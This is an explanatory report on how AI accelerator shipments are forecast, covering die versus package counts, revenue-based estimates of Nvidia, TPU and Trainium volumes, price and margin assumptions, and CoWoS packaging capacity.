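# Forecasting AI Accelerator Shipments: Supply Limits, Cloud Spending and Why Forecasts Are Revised

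## What an AI chip shipment forecast counts

An AI chip shipment forecast estimates how many AI accelerators manufacturers will deliver in a coming quarter or year. An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic that AI models require. Some accelerators are GPUs, general-purpose products that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell to many buyers. Others are custom chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, that a company orders for its own use or its own cloud. Investors use the forecasts to value chip companies, suppliers use them to plan factories, and researchers use them to estimate how fast the world's AI computing capacity is growing.

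Chip companies seldom disclose how many units they sell. Even counts of past sales are mostly estimates, according to the methodology for chip sales data published by Epoch AI, a non-profit research organization, so forecasters rarely have an official total to check against. Two careful forecasts for the same year can also differ by a factor of two because one counts pieces of silicon and the other counts finished chips.

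### From wafer to running machine

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Its Blackwell generation, which brought in most of its AI chip revenue by mid-2025, starts as blank 12-inch silicon wafers at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Hundreds of processing steps build up the transistors layer by layer. The factory then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies, tests them and sends on only those that work. Meanwhile, memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which will sit beside the processor. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang showed a film of the whole manufacturing process for Blackwell at a company conference on October 28, 2025, and the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October* includes its narration.

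TSMC then joins the processor and memory using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). In the film, one wafer of connecting wires holds 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks, enough for sixteen finished chips, or packages, each with two dies and eight stacks. Nvidia also names Taiwanese partners that do related work, including SPIL, which packages and tests chips, KYEC, which tests them, and Kinsus and Unimicron, which make the substrates that the silicon sits on.

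Working packages go to a system maker such as Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron, which mounts them on circuit boards, installs the boards in trays and the trays in a rack, and tests the result. Some system makers, called original design manufacturers (ODMs), build unbranded machines for large buyers, while others, such as Dell, sell under their own names. The rack then goes to a data center, where technicians connect it to power, cooling and the network and switch it on.

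Many of Nvidia's end customers buy through server makers and other intermediaries, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of revenue in fiscal 2026, but a direct customer can be an assembler, so these shares do not show whose data centers received the chips.

Custom chips have a different middleman. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an earlier account of Epoch's method, describes how Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom, a chip design company, handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom, so the revenue from those sales appears in Broadcom's accounts.

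### One delivery, several counts

Nvidia's best-selling Blackwell product is a rack, the NVL72. It holds 72 GPU packages and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), and each CPU forms a "superchip" with two of the GPUs. A single delivery can therefore enter a forecast in any of these ways:

| Unit | Count for one GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|
| Rack | 1 |
| Compute tray | 18 |
| Superchip | 36 |
| GPU package | 72 |
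| GPU die | 144 |
| Dollars | roughly $2.6 million to $3.5 million |

The dollar range comes from analysts' estimates that Epoch AI collected. The lowest is from the bank HSBC and the highest is from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The range covers the whole machine, including its CPUs and networking equipment, so dividing it by 72 overstates the price of a chip.

Servers are the least precise unit because one server may hold four accelerators or eight, and a forecaster has to decide whether an NVL72 is one server or eighteen. *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), a January forecast by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, gives a growth rate for AI servers, with GPU machines at 69.7% of shipments and custom-chip machines at 27.8%. Converting those figures into a number of chips requires knowing how many servers TrendForce counted in 2025 and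 how many accelerators each one held.

Unit shipments and revenue can move in opposite directions. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, reported for the research firm IDC that shipments of GPU servers fell 10.8% from a year earlier. Their average price rose 43.6%, to nearly $170,200, so revenue grew 28.1%, to $87.4 billion. Those figures imply that a little over half a million servers shipped, but they don't show whether the number of GPUs inside rose or fell. IDC also puts servers with custom chips in a separate class, "other accelerated", where revenue more than tripled, so its GPU category excludes the fastest-growing part of the market.

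The choice between counting dies and counting packages causes the most trouble, partly because Nvidia changed its own method twice. In March 2025 Huang announced that the rack for the next generation, Rubin, would be called NVL144, although it would hold 72 packages like the one before. He apologized on stage for the switch to counting dies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*. SemiAnalysis classed the new rule as "Jensen math" and predicted that it would need constant clarification. In January 2026 Nvidia went back to the name NVL72 and to counting packages, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported.

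Huang gave his best-known shipment figure between those two dates, in his October 2025 keynote, when he said that Nvidia had already shipped 6 million Blackwells. He added that each Blackwell has two GPUs "in one large package", and he described a tray of the coming Rubin machine as holding "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs". He was counting each die as a GPU, so the 6 million Blackwells were 3 million packages. Epoch AI reads the figure the same way, and its own estimate from Nvidia's revenue, 2.54 million packages through October 2025, is much closer to 3 million than to 6 million.

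The difference matters most in comparisons. Huang compared 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, which he expected through the end of 2026, with 4 million GPUs from the earlier Hopper generation over its whole life, excluding China in both cases. A Hopper package has only one die, so shipments rise fivefold in dies but two and a half times in packages. Counting dies is defensible because a Blackwell package has about twice the transistors of a Hopper one, so the die count follows the amount of silicon more closely. But readers need to know which count is used, and the press often left that out. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reported the 6 million and the 20 million as "units", next to the 4 million Hoppers, without mentioning dies.

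Dollar figures also need a stated scope. In the same speech, Huang cited half a trillion dollars of Blackwell and Rubin business and at one point placed all of it in the next five quarters. Nvidia's finance team later corrected him, Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*. The total covered the period from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, so it included chips that customers already had.

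### Produced, shipped, sold and installed

A chip also enters different counts at different times. TSMC and its partners have produced it once the package passes its tests, but it may then wait in inventory before delivery. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026, lists $9.2 billion of finished goods and $9.9 billion of work in process. At that quarter's cost of sales, the finished goods equaled almost six weeks of deliveries, although the figure covers all of Nvidia's products.

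"Shipped" can mean that a chip package has left for the system maker or that a complete machine has left for the data center, and these events can fall in different quarters. In *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025), TrendForce expected the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, in the second quarter of 2025, but expected full racks to ship in growing numbers only from the third, because system makers needed time for testing and customer approval. Forecasts of GB300 chips and GB300 racks for the second quarter could therefore be quite different and both be correct.

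Nvidia recognizes revenue when control of the goods passes to its direct customer, often the system maker, so a sale can appear in its accounts weeks or months before a cloud provider has a working machine. Installation takes even longer. In early January 2026, You and colleagues thought it very likely that Amazon had already acquired a million Trainium2 chips for its data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, but they could not confirm that all of them were running. By September 2026, Stolarski and colleagues were reporting that the speed of installation increasingly depended on power, cooling and whether buildings were ready.

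Lockwood (2026) notes in *GTC 2026 recap* that Microsoft had its first GB200 NVL72 rack running in October 2024, while OpenAI released the first model trained even partly on such racks in December 2025. That 14-month gap is probably near the long end of the wait between shipment and use, because training a leading model requires many racks and takes months, and the machines could have served existing models in the meantime. The example still shows why a shipment figure is a poor guide to the computing power in use on the same date.

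### Whose year

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on January 25, 2026, with revenue of $215.9 billion, according to Nvidia (2026). It therefore covers nearly the same months as calendar 2025. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue and a forecast of chips for calendar 2026 cover periods about eleven months apart.

Nvidia's fiscal years are easy to confuse with calendar years. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which had ended on October 25. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), published the same day, uses the calendar year in its headline. In Nvidia's numbering, the third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended in October 2025 and had revenue of $57.0 billion, about half as much.

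Quarters also vary in length. Nvidia's usually last 13 weeks, but the last quarter of fiscal 2027 has 14. Nvidia expects about $130 billion of revenue that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 12% more than the quarter before but only about 4% more per week. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise to faster production will predict too many chips for early 2027.

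Other companies' fiscal years end at different times, with Broadcom's ending around the start of November and Microsoft's in June. To add suppliers' shipments together, a forecaster has to convert them all to one calendar. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia by interpolation, spreading each fiscal quarter's estimated chips over the calendar quarters it overlaps. The result depends on an assumption about how evenly Nvidia delivered chips within the fiscal quarter.

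### Who makes the forecasts

Market research firms publish the figures that the press quotes most often. TrendForce and DIGITIMES, both in Taiwan, follow the suppliers there, and IDC, an American firm, tracks server sales worldwide. These firms release headline numbers for free in press releases or news articles and sell the detailed tables to companies and investors. This is one reason public forecasts often give a growth rate without a total.

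Analysts at banks and brokerages, such as Morgan Stanley, HSBC and Bernstein, forecast chip volumes for investors, mainly to estimate a company's revenue and the value of its shares. Investing clients pay for the research through trading commissions and fees, and some of the banks also earn money from the companies they cover. The public usually sees these estimates as numbers in news stories, without the assumptions behind them.

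SemiAnalysis is a firm that studies chips and data centers in technical detail. It publishes a newsletter and sells data and forecasts to subscribers in finance and industry. Its free articles can describe trends without giving the totals, which are reserved for paying customers. For instance, You and colleagues could see how fast SemiAnalysis thought Trainium production had grown, but not how many chips it thought had been made.

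Epoch AI publishes its data for free, along with the code for several of its estimates. It relies mainly on grants and donations. Its work on chips covers past sales more than future ones and starts from companies' reported revenue. It also takes many of its prices from SemiAnalysis, bank analysts and the press, so agreement between Epoch and one of those sources is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

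### The smaller of two answers

Each of these forecasters has to estimate both how many chips the industry can make and how many customers will buy, because the smaller number limits shipments. If factories can finish 10 million packages in a year and customers want 12 million, 10 million ship, and the unmet demand raises prices or lengthens the queue. If customers want only 8 million, about 8 million ship, and the remaining capacity sits idle or makes chips that go into inventory.

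Shipments are limited by the smaller of supply and demand, so news about the larger one should not change a forecast much. If packaging capacity is the limit, a cloud provider that raises its budget adds few chips to that year's total. New factories add just as few if demand is the limit. An extreme example of limited demand is the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. In April 2025, the US government began to require a license to sell it there. Demand collapsed, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

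A shortage of electricity is harder to classify. A buyer with no power for new racks may delay the order, which lowers demand. Or it may take delivery and store the machines, which reduces installations but not shipments.

Nvidia has to reserve supply well before it knows how much it will sell. On April 26, 2026, its commitments for manufacturing, supply and capacity totaled $119 billion. But most of its customers buy by purchase order, and they can generally cancel, change or delay an order with little notice and no penalty.

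## Estimating shipments from company revenue

Nvidia has to report its revenue every quarter, and dividing that revenue by an average price gives an estimate of how many chips it sold. A forecaster can do the same for a future quarter using expected revenue and an expected price.

Most of the error in these estimates comes from choosing which revenue to count and what price to divide it by. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains these choices for each company, so a reader can trace an estimate from the company's accounts to the chip count and see where it might be wrong.

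### From Nvidia's revenue to a chip count

Epoch AI models Nvidia's sales from 2022 onward, one quarter and one chip model at a time:

chips sold = (compute revenue × hardware share × chip model's share) ÷ average selling price

In its accounts, Nvidia divides its data center revenue into compute, which includes the AI chips, and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them.

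| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (about February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| First three quarters of fiscal 2026 (to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

An explicit breakdown was not available for 2022, so the first compute figure assumes a share of 75%.

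Compute revenue also includes software and Nvidia's cloud service, which add no chips to the count. They brought in about $2 billion in 2024, when compute revenue was around $100 billion. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue. Going from one end of that range to the other changes the chip count by only about 4%.

Splitting the revenue among chip models is harder. Nvidia does not consistently publish sales by model, but its executives often discuss them when they report earnings. In the quarter ending in January 2025, Blackwell brought in $11 billion, about a third of the total. One quarter later it made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, and by October the upgraded B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell sales. These comments are more useful for reconstructing past sales than for predicting the next quarter's. For example, executives said the transition from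 Hopper to Blackwell was "nearly complete" by April 2025, but Hopper sales rose the next quarter.

The model also simplifies the product range by treating the H100 and H200, the two main Hopper chips, as one product and setting sales of the L40, a cheaper data center GPU, to zero. The Hopper total therefore includes any L40 revenue. The model counts the weaker chips that Nvidia made for China separately, because one of them, the H20, sold for only $10,000 to $15,000 and would distort the average Hopper price.

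A rough estimate for fiscal 2025 starts with $102.3 billion of compute revenue. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud leaves about $99 billion. If the H100 and H200 accounted for 80% of that, roughly their share in 2023 and 2024, their revenue was about $79 billion. At $28,000 each, that is 2.8 million chips. A price of $25,000 would give 3.2 million and $32,000 would give 2.5 million, and both counts are within Epoch's range for 2024.

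### What a chip costs

Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a public list price may have been a 2020 server with eight A100 GPUs, listed at $199,000. Later prices come from press reports and analysts, and often don't cover the same hardware. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis put the eight GPUs in an H100 server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each, and the complete server at about $34,000 per GPU. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts' estimates for the H100 ranged from $25,000 to $40,000, but did not separate chip prices from server prices.

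The price to divide by is Nvidia's compute revenue per chip, which falls somewhere between the price of a bare GPU and that of a full server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them, and Nvidia receives nothing for the parts they add. Some of Nvidia's revenue from a server is also counted as networking rather than compute.

| Chip | Year | Epoch AI's price range |
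|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 2022 and 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 |
| B200 in GB200 systems (Blackwell) | All years | $33,000 to $42,000 |
| B300 in GB300 systems (Blackwell) | All years | $38,000 to $49,000 |

Blackwell prices are hard to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks. Dividing analysts' rack prices by the 72 packages in a rack gives $36,000 to $49,000 per package. Epoch AI lowered this range to $35,000–$40,000 to account for the rack's other equipment, then widened it to $33,000–$42,000, a step it describes as "somewhat unprincipled".

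Epoch estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75% to 80%, Nvidia would sell it for $25,000 to $32,000. This is lower than the model's price range, although nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on this chip.

Epoch estimated the GB300's price by adding 10% to 20% to the GB200's, mainly because the newer chip has about 100 gigabytes more memory. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia $1,500, which adds $6,000 to the price at a 75% margin. Any error in the estimated cost of parts is therefore multiplied by four in the estimated selling price.

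### Testing the model against Nvidia's own count

Jensen Huang's disclosures in October 2025 allow a rare test of revenue-based estimates. He put Hopper sales outside China at 4 million GPUs and $100 billion in revenue, which implies an average price of $25,000 per GPU.

Epoch AI's own estimate of Hopper revenue is higher, at about $126 billion. Dividing that by a price of $25,000 per chip gives 5 million chips, a million more than Huang reported. Dividing it by $30,000 gives 4.2 million, which he could easily have rounded to 4 million. Epoch favored the higher price for that reason, even though reports from 2024 and 2025 put the H100's price in the low to mid $20,000s.

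The full model estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs through October 2025, 8% above Nvidia's figure. This match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because Epoch had already used Nvidia's figure to choose its prices. The dataset first appeared on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that three weeks later the researchers fixed a bug that had made the code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. With the intended prices, the model estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia appeared to have sold, so the researchers raised their price assumptions, and the total barely changed.

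This was a reasonable use of a disclosure, but the figure helped set the prices, so it can't also be an independent test of them. The Hopper comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the model would have been without Huang's speech.

Blackwell is a better test of the model, which estimates 2.54 million packages, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Rounding probably doesn't explain the gap, because Huang counted 6 million dies, and 2.54 million packages at two dies each hold only about 5.1 million.

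The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. But if it overcounts Hoppers by 300,000, shifting the roughly $8 billion they account for to Blackwell would add only about 200,000 packages, less than half of the shortfall.

The model may also assume too high a price for Blackwell. At the middle of Epoch's price ranges, 2.54 million packages come to about $100 billion. If Nvidia delivered 3 million packages for the same revenue, it received about $33,000 per package. That is at the bottom of the GB200 range but within HSBC's estimate of $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU for GB200 superchips. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes. Price and product mix therefore seem the most likely causes of the difference, although Epoch did not try to determine the cause.

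The gap between the two Hopper revenue figures, $126 billion and $100 billion, has several possible causes besides rounding. Nvidia's compute revenue also included server equipment and the L40. But one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, so the L40 alone can't account for a $26 billion gap. The model may also assign too little revenue to the older A100, Blackwell or software.

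A chip's shipment and the revenue from it can also fall in different periods. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had started to ship Rubin by late 2026 but had recognized no Rubin revenue by the end of its July quarter. A model based on revenue would show no Rubin chips for that period, even if some had shipped.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a way to check shipment estimates without relying on Nvidia's statements. The method is to calculate how much memory and packaging the estimated chips would have used, then compare the result with analysts' estimates of supply. If the chips would have needed more memory than the industry made, the shipment estimate must be too high.

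### Building a price for Google's TPU

Estimating TPU shipments requires more assumptions. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips but not how much of it came from Google, and neither company reports the price of a TPU in its accounts.

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. According to its executives, custom accelerators make up about 65% to 70% of this revenue and networking chips the rest, which puts custom chips at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers for these chips that year were Google and Meta. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom, a figure it disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, is on Meta's board. Subtracting that amount leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

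The same subtraction was not possible for 2025 because Broadcom had more customers by then and did not name them. Its AI revenue was about $20 billion, and a 65% share gives $13 billion for custom chips. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom’s Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) described the three existing customers only as "believed to be" Google, Meta and ByteDance. Epoch AI estimated Google's share at about 90%, or $12 billion. Scaling the 2024 figure by the growth in Google's capital expenditure gave $12 billion to $13 billion, and other analysts estimated $11 billion to $13 billion.

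To get a price, Epoch first adds up the cost of the parts. The cost of the processor die depends on the price of a wafer, the size of the die and the yield. Epoch then adds the cost of the memory stacks, TSMC's packaging, the circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing. For the TPU v7, the total is $4,600 to $5,500.

The price to Google follows from Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

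price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. The margin is uncertain, and it has a large effect on the shipment estimate. At 50%, the same chip sells for $10,000, and $12 billion buys 1.2 million of them. At 65%, the price is about $14,300, and the number falls to 840,000.

The evidence on custom chip margins comes largely from remarks on earnings calls. In early 2024, Tan said these margins could be similar to Broadcom's overall margin, then around 75%. In 2025, Broadcom's executives consistently said they were lower. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%. Epoch settled on about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%.

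The resulting median price for the v7 is $12,000. The news site The Information reported the same price, and one analyst estimated $13,000. A semiconductor research firm put the v7 at $8,000, although its prices for three older TPUs agreed with Epoch's.

The mix of chips matters even more than the margin. A TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100, and $12 billion would buy either 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million v7 chips. Google does not publish the mix, so the model estimates it from launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts.

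In January 2026, such conversations led Epoch AI to lower its margin estimates and to assume that TPU production switches faster from one generation to the next. Its estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%. The two changes probably offset each other in the chip count, because newer chips cost more, so the same revenue implies fewer of them, while a lower margin reduces the estimated price of every chip.

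Since then, the link between Broadcom's revenue and Google's chips has weakened. Google is working with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, to avoid a 15% to 20% markup in Broadcom's full service, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). A count based on Broadcom's revenue will miss chips that Google obtains through MediaTek. Counterpoint expected MediaTek's shipments to approach 5 million units in 2028, more than ten times the 2026 level, so the undercount is fairly small at first but could soon be large.

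Broadcom has also begun to sell TPUs to other companies. *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, a SemiAnalysis article reposted by LongPort, describes a sale of about 400,000 v7 chips to the AI company Anthropic for about $10 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip, roughly twice Epoch's figure of $12,000 for sales to Google, and probably pays for more than the chip itself. A forecaster who divided the $10 billion by $12,000 would estimate more than 800,000 chips.

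### What the simulation does with uncertain inputs

Revenue, customer share, parts cost, margin and product mix are all uncertain, and they could be wrong in different directions. Epoch combines them with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles is the 90% interval. A related Epoch model of chip components uses 10,000 rounds, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

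Epoch's price range for the v7 is $9,800 to $14,700. Combining the lowest production cost with the lowest margin gives a price of $9,200, and combining the highest of each gives about $15,700. Epoch's range is narrower because a random draw seldom picks two extreme values at once.

Epoch AI's estimates have wider intervals where the chain of evidence is weaker. It estimates that Nvidia sold 215,200 A100s in the third quarter of 2022, with an interval from about 166,000 to 279,000, a factor of 1.7. For the TPU v4i in the following quarter, it estimates about 20,700, with an interval from 12,600 to 31,200, a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI says most intervals in the dataset span a factor of about two.

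Someone still has to choose the input ranges, and if the true margin is outside the assumed range, running more rounds will not correct the estimate. The simulation can also produce too narrow a range of estimates if it treats inputs as independent when they rise and fall together. An assumed price that is too high in one quarter is probably too high in the next, so the errors do not cancel out when quarters are added together.

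### How the first Trainium2 estimate came out too high

Shipments of Amazon's chips are even harder to estimate from revenue, because Amazon rents out computing time on the chips and reports no revenue from selling them. You et al. started with data centers instead. In early January 2026, they used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips.

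They then assumed that those sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of 2.5 million and a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. Half seemed reasonable because Anthropic had been using Trainium elsewhere before the two sites opened, and Amazon ran its own services on the chips. The research firm Omdia had also estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its AI chips in 2024, although many were older models.

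On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI's first estimate was about 1.8 times that number, and the disclosed number was well outside the estimate's range. On March 23, Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 1.4 million.

Two assumptions caused the error. First, the estimate counted the million chips Amazon had planned for Indiana by the end of 2025 as chips it already had. Epoch AI later put the number there at about 714,000, and the total for the two sites at a little over 1 million. With that lower two-site total and the original share, the estimate would have been about 2 million, so the site count accounts for roughly half a million of the 1.1 million excess. The rest comes from the second assumption, the share of Amazon's chips held at the two sites. If Amazon had 1.4 million chips, that share was nearly three-quarters.

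In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year, or 1.4 million if Amazon also used the capacity set aside for its next chip. You et al. thought this was too low because it was hard to reconcile with 1.3 million chips at two sites alone. But adding the roughly 300,000 chips made in 2024 to Morgan Stanley's 1.1 million gives the total Amazon disclosed. The bank's forecast was closer than Epoch's estimate, even though it was made nearly a year earlier.

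Even Amazon's count is ambiguous. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch therefore suggests allowing for an error of about 10%, which is still small compared with the original mistake.

### Dividing future revenue

To forecast shipments, analysts replace reported revenue with guidance, which is a company's own revenue forecast, or with their own estimates. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter that ends in January 2027. If 90% of that comes from data centers, 84% of data center revenue is compute and 97% of compute revenue is hardware, roughly the proportions of recent years, then about $95 billion would come from chips. Nvidia would sell 2.4 million packages at an average price of $40,000, or 1.9 million at $50,000.

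Both calculations use the same guidance, so the whole difference comes from the price. If the assumed price is too low, the forecast number of chips will be too high, and vice versa. For example, a price that is 20% too low makes the forecast 25% too high. The average price is especially uncertain in a quarter when a new chip generation arrives, because it depends on how many of the new chips customers receive.

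In October 2025, Huang projected half a trillion dollars of business and 20 million GPUs, or 10 million packages, which works out to $50,000 per package. Dividing the dollar figure by a Blackwell chip price of $40,000 would have given a forecast of 12.5 million packages, 2.5 million more than he projected. The half trillion may include networking and other equipment that the chip price leaves out.

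The price of the same chip can change from year to year. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, is unusual in publishing unit sales in its annual report. Epoch AI used these figures to calculate that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2025, at an average price of 58,760 yuan. The average was 46,560 yuan in 2024, when one customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of revenue and probably got a discount. A forecaster who predicted Cambricon's 2025 revenue perfectly but used the 2024 price would have expected 139,000 chips, 26% too many.

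A forecast of both revenue and units can be checked for consistency. Early in 2026, the news site Parameter reported that UBS expected Broadcom to ship 3.7 million TPUs that year and to earn $60 billion from AI. The site put the price of a TPU at $10,500 to $15,000, so the TPUs alone would bring in $39 billion to $56 billion. If custom chips kept their 65% share of Broadcom's AI revenue, they would bring in only $39 billion. UBS's figures are therefore consistent only if custom chips took a larger share or many of the TPUs were cheaper models.

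Later data made 3.7 million look high. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The two quarters together come to about 1.3 million, so reaching 3.7 million would require another 2.4 million from the first and fourth quarters.

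## Forecasting output from packaging capacity

Morgan Stanley based its Trainium2 forecast on packaging capacity instead of revenue, by calculating how many chips TSMC could package with Amazon's share of its capacity. Analysts do the same for Nvidia, Google and AMD. They don't need to know the selling price, and they can forecast a year or more ahead because TSMC orders its equipment long before using it. But TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity or each customer's share, so analysts have to estimate both.

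### Why analysts watch CoWoS

An accelerator's processor dies and memory stacks exchange data over thousands of connections that are too fine for an ordinary circuit board. In CoWoS packaging, the dies and memory sit on a layer called an interposer, which contains these connections. TSMC makes many interposers side by side on a 12-inch wafer, attaches the dies and memory, cuts the wafer up and mounts each piece on a substrate. A "CoWoS wafer" is a wafer of interposers, while the processor dies come from separate wafers.

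Hopper uses CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single piece of silicon. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges link neighboring dies. Each of Blackwell's two processor dies is close to the largest size that chipmaking machines can print, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025).

Virtually all high-end AI accelerators use CoWoS packaging, according to Epoch AI. Advanced processor wafers may also end up in phones, so packaging capacity is a more direct sign of accelerator output than wafer supply. Packaging has also been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce (2026). In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Packaging capacity can be used to forecast shipments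 when packaging is the binding constraint, but it gives only an upper limit when memory or another part is scarcer.

Packaging capacity is becoming a less reliable gauge of accelerator output because server CPUs have started to use CoWoS too. In May 2026, Morgan Stanley's analysts raised their estimate of the capacity AMD had booked at the packaging company ASE, mainly for a CPU called Venice, from 30,000 wafers to 50,000. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, attributed the change to strong bookings. By August, one forecast, reported in Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*, had AMD's total use of CoWoS rising from about 130,000 wafers in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027, partly because of Venice. Treating all of those wafers as accelerator capacity would make a forecast of accelerator shipments far too high. Counting only CoWoS wafers can also make a forecast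 too low, because it misses any accelerators that Intel packages with its rival method, EMIB.

### From wafers per month to finished chips

The basic calculation is short:

units = wafers × packages per wafer × yield

Analysts usually quote capacity in wafers per month at the end of a year, so they first have to convert it into wafers for the whole year. Suppose TSMC's capacity climbs evenly from 70,000 wafers per month to 100,000 over a year. The average is 85,000, so the year's output is 1.02 million wafers. If an analyst raises the year-end figure to 130,000, the average becomes 100,000 and output becomes 1.2 million. Raising the target by 30% increases that year's output by only about 18%, because most of the additional capacity arrives late. The following year benefits more, since it starts at 130,000.

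Multiplying a year-end monthly figure by 12 overstates the year's total when capacity is growing. Estimates for the end of 2025 centered on about 70,000 wafers per month, or 840,000 a year at that rate. If capacity rose evenly from the 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month that analysts estimated for the end of 2024, the 2025 total would be about 645,000. That is close to the 660,000 that IDC (2024) reported as TSMC's target.

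The number of packages per wafer depends mostly on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the areas of the dies and memory stacks, working out the interposer's dimensions and counting how many fit on a round wafer. Chan and colleagues published their own figures for Nvidia's main GPUs, along with the number of wafers they expected each to use in 2026:

| GPU | Packages per wafer | Wafers in 2026 | Implied packages |
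|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper) | 27 | 75,000 | 2.03 million |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 14 | 390,000 | 5.46 million |
| R200 (Rubin) | 8 | 260,000 | 2.08 million |

A wafer holds 27 Hoppers but only eight Rubins. Moving 100,000 wafers from B300 to Rubin reduces output by 600,000 packages, even with the same packaging capacity. Forecasting Nvidia's shipments therefore requires forecasting its product mix as well as the number of wafers it uses.

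The last column is wafers multiplied by packages per wafer, with no separate allowance for defects. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) put the CoWoS yield above 98% in May. At a 98% yield, the Rubin allocation produces 2.04 million working packages, or 4.08 million dies, enough for about 28,000 NVL72 racks. At 90%, it produces 1.87 million. A new design may start with a lower yield, as Blackwell did, and each failed package also wastes the dies and memory already attached.

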